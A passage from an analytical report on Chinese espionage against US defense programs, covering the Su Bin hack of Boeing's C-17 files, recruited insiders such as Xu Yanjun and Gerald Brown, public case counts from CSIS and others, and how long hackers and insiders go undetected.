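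Boeing seems to have disputed even that. SC Magazine's *The long and winding road* reported that the company denied that its networks had been successfully compromised. The article gives the wrong length for Su's sentence, so it may have simplified Boeing's statement too. A blanket denial is hard to reconcile with a listing that matched Boeing's folders and a guilty plea that named Boeing as a victim.

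It is also unclear whether the C-17 files were classified. The hacker boasted that they came from a "secret network" that was normally isolated and could be connected only after project staff verified a code. He described 18 domains and about 10,000 machines inside Boeing, protected by firewalls and intrusion detection systems. But Nextgov reported no evidence that the files included classified information. The hacker or a translator may have used "secret" to mean a restricted part of an unclassified network.

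The State Department confirmed that at least one of the manuals, a supplement on the aircraft's mission computer, contained export-controlled technical data. Kidwell writes that much of the other material was neither classified nor export-controlled.

For a time the FBI suspected that someone inside Boeing had helped. In a 2013 affidavit, an agent argued that one manager had the necessary access, technical knowledge and connections to China. According to employment records the manager gave The Washington Post, he had no job involving the C-17 until April 2011, more than a year after the hacker got in. Six current and former colleagues also disputed the FBI's account of his role. An appeals court later found that the government had probable cause for a secret search of his home. However, prosecutors never charged him with espionage or hacking, and the emails between Su and the hacker are enough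 to explain the theft without his involvement.

### The fighter files

The F-22 and F-35 fighters attracted more attention in the case than the C-17, but the court papers describe much less material on them. The Register reported that investigators believed 220 megabytes of data related to the F-22, about a three-hundredth of the amount claimed for the C-17. The Daily Beast says the group took tens of thousands of files on the two fighters. These accounts can both be true only if the F-22 files were very small or most of the files concerned the F-35.

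The F-22 material in the sentencing papers concerns a launcher that pushes missiles out of a bay inside the aircraft. Carrying missiles inside makes the plane harder to detect on radar. On April 4, 2010, the hacker sent Su photographs of a computer monitor showing pages from an EDO training presentation on this launcher. The FBI later showed five such images to Nicolas DeSimini, who had written the presentation with a small team.

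DeSimini said the original was more than 140 pages long and contained schematics, photographs and performance figures. He said someone who studied all of it could reverse-engineer much of the work behind the launcher. Five photographed pages would reveal less. The hacker may have had the complete file and sent Su a sample, but the images alone do not prove it.

The main F-35 exhibit was a flight test plan. It laid out how many aircraft Lockheed would test, for how many hours, and with which instruments and techniques. Korstian, who was responsible for producing it, said it took 59,959 hours of work. In March 2012, Su modified a version that mixed English and Chinese, and in May he emailed it to the hacker. In another email, quoted by Defense News, he wrote that F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels".

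Korstian noticed that Su's version differed slightly from his own. Lockheed had finished the original plan in 2001, but Su's included pictures of a modified Boeing 737 for testing F-35 electronics, which did not exist then. The cover also had a different export certification number and team logo. Someone had therefore updated the plan before Su sent it, and the hackers probably stole a later copy, which could have come from Lockheed or a company it shared data with.

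Neither the plea agreement nor the sentencing response connects the test plan in Su's email with the intrusions reported in 2009. Both episodes involve the F-35 and point to China, but the test plan does not show that Su's partners took the several terabytes of data described in the Journal's report.

Other targets appear in the case only as claims by the hackers. They listed 32 American military projects and said they had taken 20 gigabytes from another military contractor through its file transfer server. They also said they controlled the website of a joint Indian-Russian missile program and were waiting for a chance to get further in. Prosecutors did not need to prove each claim to convict Su, so the full list is more reliable as evidence of what the group wanted than of what it obtained.

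### Later thefts from small suppliers

A 2016 breach in Australia shows how weak a supplier's security can be. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, described it at a conference in Sydney in October 2017. The hacked aerospace engineering firm had about 50 employees, only one of whom looked after its computers, and was several layers of subcontracting below the defense department.

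The intruder got in through a help desk server with a flaw that the firm had left unpatched for a year. The firm used the same administrator password across its servers, so anyone who got into one could get into the others. Some of its internet-facing services still had default passwords such as "admin". This intruder hardly needed to hide, unlike the one at Boeing, who had described firewalls and a maze of 10,000 machines.

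The hacker copied about 30 gigabytes of files on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a kit for turning ordinary bombs into guided ones, and several Australian naval vessels. Clarke said one diagram of a ship was so detailed that a viewer could zoom in on the captain's chair. Australian officials described the data as commercially sensitive but unclassified, although some of it fell under American export rules. They did not say how much of the data concerned the F-35, and they did not publicly identify the hacker.

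The Navy theft of 2018 was much larger and, if the reports are right, more serious. Nakashima and Paul Sonne reported in The Washington Post that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes from a contractor that January and February. The contractor worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, which develops submarines and underwater weapons.

The stolen material included signals and sensor data, information on cryptographic systems in submarine radio rooms, a submarine unit's electronic warfare library, and data on Sea Dragon, a secretive project involving a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines. The contractor kept all of this on its unclassified network, but officials told the Post that the files could be considered classified when combined.

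Like the F-35 report of 2009, the story is weakened by its reliance on unnamed officials, and the Post withheld some details at the Navy's request. But its precise figure and list of contents suggest that investigators knew more about what was taken. The story also weakens the earlier report's reassurance that the most sensitive systems were kept off the internet, since that protects them only if contractors do not assemble equally sensitive material elsewhere.

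Hackers were still getting in through suppliers in 2025. In November of that year, Google's security company Mandiant described a campaign against aerospace and defense companies by a group it linked to Iran. The hackers sometimes broke into a supplier first, then used its legitimate remote connection to enter the larger company's network. A supplier could therefore be useful to them even if it held no designs, whereas the Australian firm's value to hackers had been the files on its own servers. Mandiant detailed the group's tools and methods but did not name the victims or give a total for the stolen data.

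## How do spies combine recruitment with hacking?

An intelligence service with both recruiters and hackers can use them against the same target. An employee can install the hackers' software on a company computer, or an officer can find an engineer online and ask him to bring his files abroad. Not every theft combines the two, since Mak and Chung did not need hackers and Su Bin's partners seem to have managed without anyone inside Boeing.

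### Employees who helped hackers

In October 2018, American prosecutors announced charges against ten Chinese nationals over a campaign to steal technology for a jet engine. A French aerospace manufacturer and an American company were developing the engine together, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time. The engine was for airliners, but the methods would work equally well against a company that makes fighter engines.

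The Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, allegedly ran the operation. It began with hacking, and by January 8, 2010, the group was inside the network of Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine manufacturer in Los Angeles. The hackers wanted the company's data and planned to use its website as a "watering hole", a site that infects visitors' computers. They also broke into companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine.

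Almost four years later, by November 2013, two employees at the French manufacturer's office in Suzhou, Jiangsu, were allegedly working for the MSS branch. One of them, Tian Xi, allegedly received malware from his MSS handler and put it on a company computer on January 25, 2014.

The other, Gu Gen, was the office's head of information technology and security. On February 26, foreign law enforcement told the company that its systems contained malware, and Gu warned the conspirators. That day, an intelligence officer and a hacker arranged the deletion of an internet domain that linked the malware to one of the group's accounts.

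Tian and Gu both helped the hackers, but prosecutors did not accuse either man of copying a drawing. Tian got the malware onto a machine, so no one had to break in from outside or trick an employee into clicking a link. Gu gave the hackers a warning that they might not have received in time from anyone else. As head of security, he would normally be among the first people the company told about malware, which made him an excellent person to recruit.

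One manager seems to have been in charge of both recruitment and hacking. *Chinese Intel Agents Indicted for 5-Year IP Theft Campaign* (Peters, 2018) reports that Zha Rong, a division director in the Jiangsu branch, allegedly oversaw the operation and recruited the insiders. If so, he could pick whichever method suited each company. Suzhou was a convenient place to recruit because his officers could meet the employees in their own province. Recruiting at a parts supplier in Oregon would have been much harder, and the group allegedly hacked that company without inside help.

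None of the ten has been tried on these allegations. Dark Reading reported that none of them was in American custody when prosecutors announced the charges. The department's account describes at least six target companies but places insiders at only one, so it is evidence that hackers sometimes use employees but doesn't show that they usually need them.

### Xu Yanjun and the engineer's laptop

Xu Yanjun worked for the same Jiangsu branch, and the evidence against him is stronger because it was tested at trial. He was a career intelligence officer who joined in 2003 and rose to deputy division director, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He often used the name Qu Hui with foreign experts and posed as an official of a provincial science association. He mostly approached people with connections to China, including employees of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran.

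Xu and his colleagues paid experts to travel to China, supposedly to lecture at a university, according to Fortune (2022). In March 2017, a GE Aviation engineer who specialized in the company's composite fan blades received such an invitation through LinkedIn. No other company had managed to duplicate GE's composite fan.

The engineer was to speak at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Xu later asked him to bring his work computer to a meeting, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The FBI took over the engineer's identity and lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the engineer.

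The recruiters found an engineer with the right specialty on LinkedIn and sent him that first message there, without hacking anything. A list of names like the ones Su Bin sent his partners would be as useful to a recruiter as to a hacker.

The request for the laptop is harder to classify as insider theft or hacking. If the engineer had knowingly let Xu copy it, he would have been an insider. If an officer had secretly copied it during the engineer's lecture, the engineer would have been a victim of unauthorized computer access. GE might not have noticed in either case, because copying a disconnected laptop abroad leaves no trace in the company's network logs.

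Xu was convicted in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2024. Prosecutors proved he had recruited aviation employees to travel to China and had solicited their companies' information. The FBI's intervention suggests that China didn't get the fan design from this engineer.

### Su Bin and the pilots

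Su Bin, who had chosen files for the hackers inside Boeing's network, appeared in another case after his release from prison. In February 2026, FBI agents arrested Gerald Brown, a retired Air Force major, on charges of training Chinese military pilots without a license. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026) alleges that Brown used an intermediary to negotiate his contract with Su.

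Su now runs Stratos Aviation China, which American officials suspect of recruiting Western pilots for the Chinese military, according to World Journal's *新聞眼／密訓解放軍 美空戰英雄的沉淪*, a retelling of a Wall Street Journal report. Prosecutors describe Su and the intermediary as co-conspirators, but neither is a defendant in the case.

Brown left active duty in 1996, before the F-35 existed. He learned about the aircraft as a contract instructor on its flight simulator, most recently for Lockheed Martin. An FBI official called him a former F-35 "instructor pilot", which could give the wrong impression that he flew it in the Air Force.

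He allegedly began discussing the job in China while he still worked at Lockheed. According to 박, in *해킹보다 무서운 중국의 정보전…표적은 퇴역 조종사였다*, a South Korean newspaper article, he sent the intermediary his résumé on October 3, 2023, and Lockheed fired him on November 28. The next day he went to the Chinese consulate in Chicago for a visa, and in December he flew to China.

On his first day there, Brown allegedly answered questions about the US Air Force for three hours. In later court filings, prosecutors allege that Brown taught courses on electronic warfare and on suppressing enemy air defenses, met Chinese military intelligence officials 10 to 15 times, and spoke about the F-35 at a military conference in Beijing (Rempfer, 2026, *Retired fighter pilot taught Chinese airmen secret US tactics, feds say*).

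He reportedly earned $18,000 a month plus a travel allowance of $36,000 a year. The total of $252,000 a year is probably the source of the widely quoted $250,000 salary.

Brown was hired for what he knew, but he allegedly carried files as well, in an episode that resembles Xu's request for the laptop. In May 2024 he allegedly traveled to South Korea, where he had once worked, met American airmen and collected documents that Chinese military intelligence wanted. When he got back, he let Chinese officials copy the contents of his electronic devices.

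Experts disagree about how much Brown could have given away. Peter Layton, a former Australian air force officer, said a simulator instructor may teach only takeoffs, landings and instrument flying, "so possibly no tactics" (Lendon, 2026, *Former US F-35 instructor charged with conspiring to train Chinese military*). He said this just after the arrest, before the filings about electronic warfare courses. John Waters, a retired F-16 pilot, told Rempfer that outside observers of a foreign air force can misread what they see, and that someone like Brown could correct them.

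Waters is describing tacit knowledge. The F-35 test plan found in Su's email set out how Lockheed meant to test the aircraft, but a Chinese pilot with questions about how Americans fight would not find the answers in it. Su may have turned to pilots simply because his contacts were still useful in that business after his hacking conviction, so the move doesn't show that stolen files had proved insufficient.

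China's interest in pilots goes beyond the Su case. In 2017 American prosecutors brought similar charges against Daniel Duggan, a former Marine pilot, accusing him of teaching Chinese pilots to take off from and land on aircraft carriers. Australian police arrested him in 2022, and in February 2026 he was still awaiting extradition. In 2024 the United States and four allies warned that the Chinese military was still recruiting current and former Western military personnel.

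Brown has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say that prosecutors have exaggerated and badly distorted his work in China, and that his Chinese employer fired him. A judge released him in April on a $200,000 bond, and he moved to house arrest at his sister's home in Minnesota. He was awaiting trial as of mid-2026, according to World Journal. A conviction would not establish that China learned F-35 secrets, because training a foreign military without a license is illegal even if the lessons contain no secrets.

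### Fake workers and fake employers

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* (February 2026) describes constant cyber operations against defense companies by states and criminals. Spies can also get access by applying for jobs. North Korean groups place IT workers at defense firms, both to spy and to earn money, according to Briefly's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns*, a short digest of press coverage of Google's findings.

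In a typical scheme, the worker applies for a remote job under a false or borrowed identity. The company sends a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice keeps it switched on and connected. The worker then controls the laptop from abroad, so the connection appears to come from inside the United States.

A fake employee who is there for the salary has good reason to avoid any theft that might expose him, so the number of fake employees would be a poor estimate of the number of thefts. He might still steal designs after the company dismisses him if it is slow to close his account.

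A worker who is hired after passing the interview himself is an insider, because the company chose him and gave him access, even though it didn't know his real name. If an accomplice passes the interview and someone else then uses the account, the second person is an intruder, like a hacker with a stolen password. Telling these two cases apart may require a recording of the interview.

A hacker poses as a recruiter at a well-known company and sends an engineer a job description that contains malware. If the engineer opens it on a work computer, the hacker may get into the employer's network. This looks like recruitment, but it is a network intrusion because the engineer agreed only to read about a job. North Korean hackers have similarly exploited trust in familiar names by impersonating defense organizations in the United States and Germany.

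### A rule for mixed cases

Investigators can classify cases that combine recruitment with hacking by looking only at the step in which the information left the owner's control. If the owner had given the thief the access used in that step, the case is insider theft. Otherwise, it is a network intrusion. This rule spares investigators from guessing what the spies could have managed by other means. They can record any help from the other channel, such as planting malware or warning of an investigation, in a separate note. If the theft failed, they can classify the case by the planned method.

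Under this rule, the alleged theft from the French engine maker is a network intrusion with insider help, and the break-ins at the American parts suppliers are intrusions without it. Tian's part may have been essential, which would be a reason to call the French case insider theft. But nobody can say whether the hackers would eventually have got in without him, and they allegedly got into several similar companies without an insider. The separate note records his role in either case.

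Xu's approach to the GE engineer was an attempted insider theft. It involved no hacking, because a LinkedIn message is not unauthorized access. If Xu had planned to copy the engineer's laptop secretly, the case would count as an attempted intrusion.

Brown's case is an alleged insider theft. He had lost his access by the time he reached China, but he had learned about the F-35 through a job that gave him access, and he carried the information out of the country in his memory. Su's hacking record doesn't change the label because hacking was not a step in this operation. The documents from South Korea need a separate entry because Brown no longer worked there, and their label depends on whether he took them himself or, if not, who gave them to him.

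Prosecutors charged both conspiracies in the 2018 indictment under the main federal law against hacking, according to Kahn (2018), in *Justice Department Charges Chinese Intelligence Officers and Recruits in Commercial Hacking Conspiracy*. Anyone counting cases by statute would therefore record the jet-engine campaign as hacking and miss Tian and Gu. Jaros and colleagues' study of insiders would also miss them, because it covers only people convicted of removing Defense Department material.

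Cases counted as hacking probably involve more undetected insiders than cases counted as insider theft involve undetected hackers. Investigators may be able to tell from a log when malware started running on a computer but not who put it there, and a company that has removed the malware may not look much further. Prosecutors building a case against an employee, by contrast, have to explain how he got the files. This doesn't justify assuming that every clever intrusion had an inside accomplice. The FBI suspected a Boeing manager of helping Su's partners but never produced the evidence to charge him.

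## Which channel accounts for more known cases?

Hackers account for slightly more of the known cases than insiders do, at least in the main public list of Chinese espionage against the United States. This difference depends on what the compilers decided to count.

### What CSIS counted

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The last entry dates from February 2023. Among the cases where the researchers could identify the actor and the intent, 46 percent involved cyber espionage. Twenty-nine percent sought military technology, 54 percent sought commercial technology, and 17 percent sought information on civilian agencies or politicians.

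CSIS broke down its cases by method and by target separately, so its figures don't show what share of the military cases were hacks, which is the number needed to compare defense losses.

The researchers left out espionage against other countries and against American firms or people in China. They also left out cases of smuggling controlled goods to China and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property. Many of these lawsuits presumably concern employees who changed jobs. In the extreme case where none involved hacking, including them would cut the cyber share from 46 percent to about 7 percent.

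The 46 percent is also less exact than it looks. CSIS says it found 104 instances of Chinese cyber espionage in the last ten years, and it put its cyber cases in an appendix. Since 104 is 46 percent of 224, CSIS may have divided one total by the other. But some of the appendix entries are more than ten years old, and a few do not describe hacks. One from October 2020 records a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson calling the United States an "empire of hacking". On a plain reading, about 115 entries in the main list, just over half, describe hacking or something close to it. The survey probably does not support an estimate more precise than "about half".

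### The other 54 percent

About thirty of the non-cyber entries do not involve an employee taking an employer's information. They include the Chinese balloon that the United States shot down in February 2023, an American's undisclosed lobbying for Beijing, agents' stalking of Chinese dissidents, and other cases of influence work, harassment, visa fraud or illegal purchases. Without these entries, insiders make up at most about 40 percent of the list, which is below the hackers' share.

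CSIS also reports that 10 percent of the actors were non-Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. This is not the insider share either, because a Chinese citizen who copies files from his American employer is also an insider, and CSIS would presumably have counted him among the 41 percent who were private Chinese citizens.

The 10 percent may partly reflect a change in how the researchers sorted the cases. An earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, listed 152 incidents, of which 33 percent, or about 50, involved non-Chinese actors. Even if none of the cases added later involved such a person, those 50 would make up 22 percent of the later edition's 224. The earlier actor shares add up to 108 percent, so one case could evidently fall into two groups, whereas the later shares add up to exactly 100.

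The survey also mistakenly lists some cases more than once. The entries for April 2005 and April 2006 use identical words to describe an intrusion into NASA networks managed by Lockheed Martin and Boeing, and the earlier edition has only the 2006 entry. A campaign against 23 gas pipeline companies appears in both June 2012 and February 2013. Among the non-cyber cases, at least six people appear twice, including Xu Yanjun, whom CSIS lists once for his attempts to recruit aviation experts and again for his conviction. Because both cyber and non-cyber cases are repeated, removing the repeats would hardly change the cyber share.

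The entries also vary greatly in how much they cover. A single line for February 2013 covers a Chinese military unit that had hacked 115 American victims since 2006, and another covers the Defense Science Board's list of compromised weapons. Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung get one line each. If CSIS had counted victims, hacking would be far ahead, but a count of named thieves would probably favor insiders, because many hacking entries name nobody.

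A stricter standard of proof would change the total too. CSIS included U.S. Steel's accusation that Chinese government hackers had stolen its production techniques, and attacks on newspapers that it says were "presumed" to come from China. In *Here to stay*, its study of Chinese state hacking, the Berlin think tank MERICS includes a hack only if several cybersecurity firms attributed it to the same source or a democratic government attributed it and explained why. Some of the CSIS entries might fail that test. But the MERICS study covers only hacks, so it can't be used to compare hacking with insider theft.

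### Eftimiades's collection

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency officer, has built a much larger collection of cases. He described 274 cases since 2000 in *The Diplomat*, shortly after the jet-engine indictment of October 2018. Eftimiades (2020) referred to a study of 595 cases. Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025) reported that the total had reached 855 by February 2025, and SpyCast's *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases* (2025), a podcast interview from that April, gave a total of about 900.

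This collection is large but helps little in comparing the two channels. In the Diplomat article, Eftimiades sorted his cases by the law the spies had broken, into traditional espionage, economic espionage, illegal exports and covert political action. He had no category for hacking, so a hacker and an employee who stole the same trade secret for China would both count as economic espionage.

Illegal exports of military technology, and of "dual-use" technology that also has civilian uses, made up 54 percent of the Chinese activity against the United States in that early set. Economic espionage made up 23.5 percent and traditional espionage 18 percent. CSIS deliberately excluded smuggling, so its researchers would have left out most of the illegal export cases. The growth from 274 to 900 cases therefore can't be used to update the CSIS figures.

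Later summaries divide the cases by Chinese agency. Probe International attributes half of the 855 cases to the Ministry of State Security and almost 30 percent to the Chinese military. Both have recruited people and hacked networks, so this breakdown does not separate insider theft from network intrusion either.

Eftimiades also recorded how the spies tried to hide their activity. In 54 of the 274 cases, about a fifth, they made no real attempt and used their true names in ordinary emails, texts and phone calls. Careful spies are presumably harder to catch, so any collection of known cases probably overrepresents careless ones.

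### Reports from cleared contractors

Cleared contractors report suspicious contacts to DCSA, the agency that oversees them, and DCSA publishes its findings in *Targeting U.S. Technologies*. In the latest edition, the most common tactic was submitting a résumé, at 28 percent, according to ClearanceJobs' *Why Your Hiring Process May Be Your Greatest Security Risk* (2026). The article describes this as a shift from cyber intrusions toward people.

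A suspicious contact is only an approach, so the share of contacts that involve résumés doesn't measure how much technology insiders steal. A company that rejects a suspicious applicant has probably lost nothing. Applicants are also easier to notice than intruders, because an applicant has to send the company his résumé while an intruder tries to go unnoticed. A high share of résumés may mean that foreign governments are trying harder to place insiders, or that contractors have become better at spotting odd applications.

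The number of reports is also a poor guide to the amount of espionage. Contractors sent in more than 39,000 reports in fiscal year 2015, according to *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, published by DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service. In fiscal year 2021 they sent nearly 24,000, according to HSToday. This drop of almost 40 percent does not show that foreign spying fell by that much, because the total also depends on what contractors notice and choose to report. After reviewing the 2021 reports, DCSA found that thousands were of counterintelligence concern and probably involved a foreign attempt to get technology or compromise an employee. The rest were presumably innocent or impossible to assess.

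### "Preferred" and "most damaging"

CSIS calls hacking China's "preferred mode of espionage", while Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls insiders the "most damaging vector". The first claim is about how often China uses a method and the second is about how much harm it does, so both could be true if hacks are more common but the average insider theft is worse.

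CSIS's own list gives its claim some support, but "preferred" is a strong word for a method that accounts for about half of the known cases. A government may also hack more often simply because each attempt takes few resources.

The ITIF claim has much less support. It appears among the key takeaways on the paper's first page, but ITIF never compares the total harm from insiders with the total harm from hackers in the rest of the paper. ITIF comes closest when it calls "persistent penetrations", such as Chung's long career at Rockwell and Boeing, "uniquely damaging" because they keep China up to date, but there it is comparing employees who stay and keep stealing with employees who steal once and leave.

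The argument about staying up to date is sensible, but it applies to hackers too. A hacker who remains in a company's network can collect new designs as engineers finish them. The same paper describes one hacking campaign that lasted from 2006 to 2018 and another from 2011 to 2018.

The paper gives dollar figures for a few insider cases. Companies had spent about $120 million developing the food-packaging coatings that one chemist stole, though their losses from the theft may have been very different. The paper also says that Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's method of making white pigment, had to forfeit $278 million in illegal profits. This is probably a misprint for $27.8 million, because the two contracts the paper describes total $24 million. There are no comparable figures for the hacks.

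Most insider cases in the paper have little to do with weapons. Apart from Chung's, the clearest defense case is that of Yu Long, whom agents arrested in 2014 as he tried to fly to China with documents on the F-22 and F-35 engines. ITIF may still be right that insiders do more harm, but the paper illustrates this view with examples and does not test it.

### How reporting can change the answer

Even a perfect list of known cases could misrepresent hacking's share of all cases if one kind of theft becomes public more often than the other. Suppose the public knows of 100 cases, and 46 are hacks. If 20 percent of hacks become public but only 10 percent of other cases do, there were 230 hacks and 540 other cases, so hacking accounts for about 30 percent of the total. If the rates are reversed, there were 460 hacks and 270 other cases, and hacking's share is about 63 percent.

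These percentages are invented, but the result depends only on their two-to-one ratio. For hacks to make up half of all cases, known and unknown, they would need to be only about 15 percent less likely than the others to become known.

The count of known cases could plausibly be biased toward either channel. Security companies publish reports on hacking groups, partly to advertise their skills, and any one of a group's victims may expose the group, whereas an employer can dismiss a dishonest engineer quietly. But a company may never notice a hacker who steals its files, so intrusions may be undercounted too.

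Shedd (2026), in written testimony to a House committee on China, said that many private companies remain in denial about Chinese theft. He quoted former Attorney General Eric Holder as saying that companies either know they have been compromised or don't know it. That would sound equally true whether most of the undetected thieves were hackers or employees.

The bias can also change over time. In September 2015 China and the United States agreed not to hack companies for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016, according to ITIF. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned at the time that the hackers might have become stealthier. CSIS also found that reported incidents fell sharply after the agreement, but the decline reversed within a year. CSIS acknowledges that the longer-term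 rise since 2009 may partly reflect the government's greater willingness to name China.

The public lists are small compared with the FBI's caseload. In January 2022, then FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). He said it opened a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours, or roughly 730 a year, whereas CSIS lists about ten incidents a year. Many investigations never lead to charges, so most of the difference may not be theft. But if a tenth of the 2,000 investigations uncovered a theft that never became public, they would nearly double the CSIS list, and a few dozen more hackers or insiders among them would be enough to change which channel accounted for more cases.

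## How long does each kind of theft go undetected?

Insiders who succeed in passing on secrets typically continue for one to five years. Companies typically discover hackers who spy on them after about four months. Both figures cover only detected thefts, so they are probably too low.

For the best-known defense cases, either the first theft or its discovery is often hard to date.

| Case | First theft or break-in | Discovery | Interval | What gave it away |
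|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongfan Chung | 1985 (1979 for his first letter to China) | October 2005 to September 2006 | About 21 years (27 from the letter) | Papers in Chi Mak's home, then Chung's trash |
| Chi Mak | Allegedly by 1983 | By about April 2004 | About 21 years, if the allegation is right | A tip |
| Peter Williams | About 2022 | By 2025 | Up to about 3 years | Unclear |
| Chenguang Gong | March 30, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear; the copying took less than 4 weeks | Unclear |
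| F-35 contractors | Unclear | By April 2009 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Boeing (C-17 files) | By January 2010 | By 2013 | Less than 4 years | Unclear |
| French engine maker's Suzhou office | January 25, 2014 (malware planted) | February 26, 2014 | 32 days | A warning from foreign law enforcement |
| Unnamed US defense organization | Mid-January 2021 | By November 2021 | About 10 months | Unclear |

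### How the FBI found Chung and Mak

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did it take so long to catch spy for China?* put the delay in Chung's case at 27 years, counting from 1979. But that year he sent a professor only course materials, a book and some magazine articles. The earliest delivery of company material that the appeals judges accepted was in 1985, and counting from then gives a delay of about 21 years. Judge Carney wrote in July 2009 that Chung had been an agent "for over thirty years". That is right only if Chung began before his earliest known letter, or if the judge included the years after the FBI searched his house.

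The FBI came across Chung by accident. In October 2005, agents searching Mak's home found Chung's contact details in several address books. They interviewed Chung in April 2006, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, and he told them he had met Mak in 1992. In June 2006 they searched Mak's home again and found the 1987 letter to Chung from Gu Weihao, the Chinese aviation official, and a list of questions about aviation technology. Mak had no access to such technology, so the FBI suspected that the list was for Chung.

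Agents then began searching Chung's trash. Between August 4 and September 1, they found more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents that he had tucked between the pages of Chinese newspapers, as Graber recounts. On September 11, Chung agreed to let them search his house.

Boeing's own security had not exposed Chung. The agents' main reason to look in his trash was Gu's letter, which Mak had kept for 19 years.

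Investigators may also have lost evidence because of the delay. Chung's journals record that he "got rid of old newspaper" 27 times between November 2004 and August 2006. Some of those bundles may have held only newspapers, but if he was already hiding documents in them, he had thrown away part of his collection before anyone looked for it.

Mak's case began with a tip. A New Yorker article reposted by China Watch Canada (2014) describes it as a warning about a possible espionage threat at his employer, Power Paragon. *Chasing Chi*, a Publishers Weekly review of a memoir by the FBI agent James Gaylord, describes a tip about Mak's own suspicious activities. According to The New York Sun's *FBI Frets in Spy Case Over China*, a Washington Times reporter wrote that the information came from someone inside China's security apparatus. If so, Power Paragon's security staff played no part in the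 discovery.

Nobody discussed the source of the tip at Mak's trial. Edward Appel, a former FBI counterintelligence executive, told the Sun that prosecutors often leave out the intelligence that started an investigation. This is one reason the causes of discovery are poorly documented.

The FBI then watched Mak for about 18 months before arresting him on October 28, 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once-hyped Chinese ‘spy’ case goes to the jury*. Agents put cameras in his house and microphones in his car and work cubicle. The newspaper's earlier article, *Spy Probe Lasted a Year*, gave a shorter period and added that agents had secretly searched the house and intercepted his email. Agents had presumably left Mak in his job to see what he would send and to whom, so counting his time to detection up to his arrest would make it more than a year too long.

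It is much harder to say when Mak started. Officials alleged that he had spied for two decades, and if they were right, he went undetected for about that long. But the attempted exports for which the jury convicted him took place in October 2005, when he was already under surveillance, so they did not go undetected.

### When companies noticed the hackers

The best public timeline of an intrusion at a defense organization is in *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information*, an October 2022 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA concluded that several hacking groups had probably broken into the unnamed organization and that some had kept their access for a long time.

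The earliest known intruders reached the organization's email server by mid-January 2021 and were searching mailboxes within four hours. In February they spent three days exploring the network and collecting contract documents from shared drives. They packed the documents into pieces of about 3 megabytes. From late July to mid-October, hackers used a custom program to copy out the remaining sensitive files.

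CISA began its response in November 2021, about ten months after the break-in. By then the hackers had apparently taken most of what they wanted, so the discovery could do little except prevent further thefts. Some hackers still had access until mid-January 2022, probably because they were using legitimate usernames and passwords.

The dates for the other hacking cases are less precise. The FBI's 2013 affidavit about the Boeing manager shows that investigators knew about the C-17 theft by then. The hacker was inside Boeing's network by January 2010, so the theft went undetected for less than four years, and possibly much less. Officials must have known about the F-35 intrusions before they described them to reporters, so the April 2009 story gives only the latest possible date of detection.

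The French engine maker learned about the malware at its Suzhou office 32 days after Tian Xi allegedly planted it. But the wider campaign had been going on for years, as the same group had allegedly been inside Capstone Turbine's network four years earlier.

### How long American spies last

A few famous cases are a poor guide to how long insiders usually go undetected. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, Herbig (2017) studied a broader set of 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses, using a database kept by PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center. She grouped them by the year their offenses began.

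| Began | People | Caught before passing anything | Less than 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

In all three periods, people who passed something on spied for a median of between one and five years. Long careers like Chung's are unusual but not extraordinary, since 56 of the 209 people spied for five years or more. However, most of the 209 gave national security information to a foreign government, and relatively few were engineers who took weapons designs.

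Herbig attributes the many failures of the 1980s to young enlisted servicemen who tried ineptly to sell secrets. Among the spies of that decade whose first step is known, 39 percent began by contacting a foreign embassy. The FBI reportedly watches the entrances of embassies likely to receive secrets and tries to tap their phones, so a volunteer could give himself away before delivering anything. This surveillance was evidently far from complete, because nobody stopped Chung's 1985 delivery through a Chinese consul.

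Herbig calls the decline in long careers, from 37 to 18 percent, heartening. The initial drop, between people who began before 1980 and those who began in the 1980s, comes entirely from the rise in early arrests. Among people who passed information, 40 percent of those who began before 1980 lasted at least five years, as did 42 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 25 percent of those who began later.

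Some of that later fall may be due to the study ending in 2015. A spy who started in 2012 could not have gone undetected for five years by then, and one who started in 2000 and was still undetected would not be in the data.

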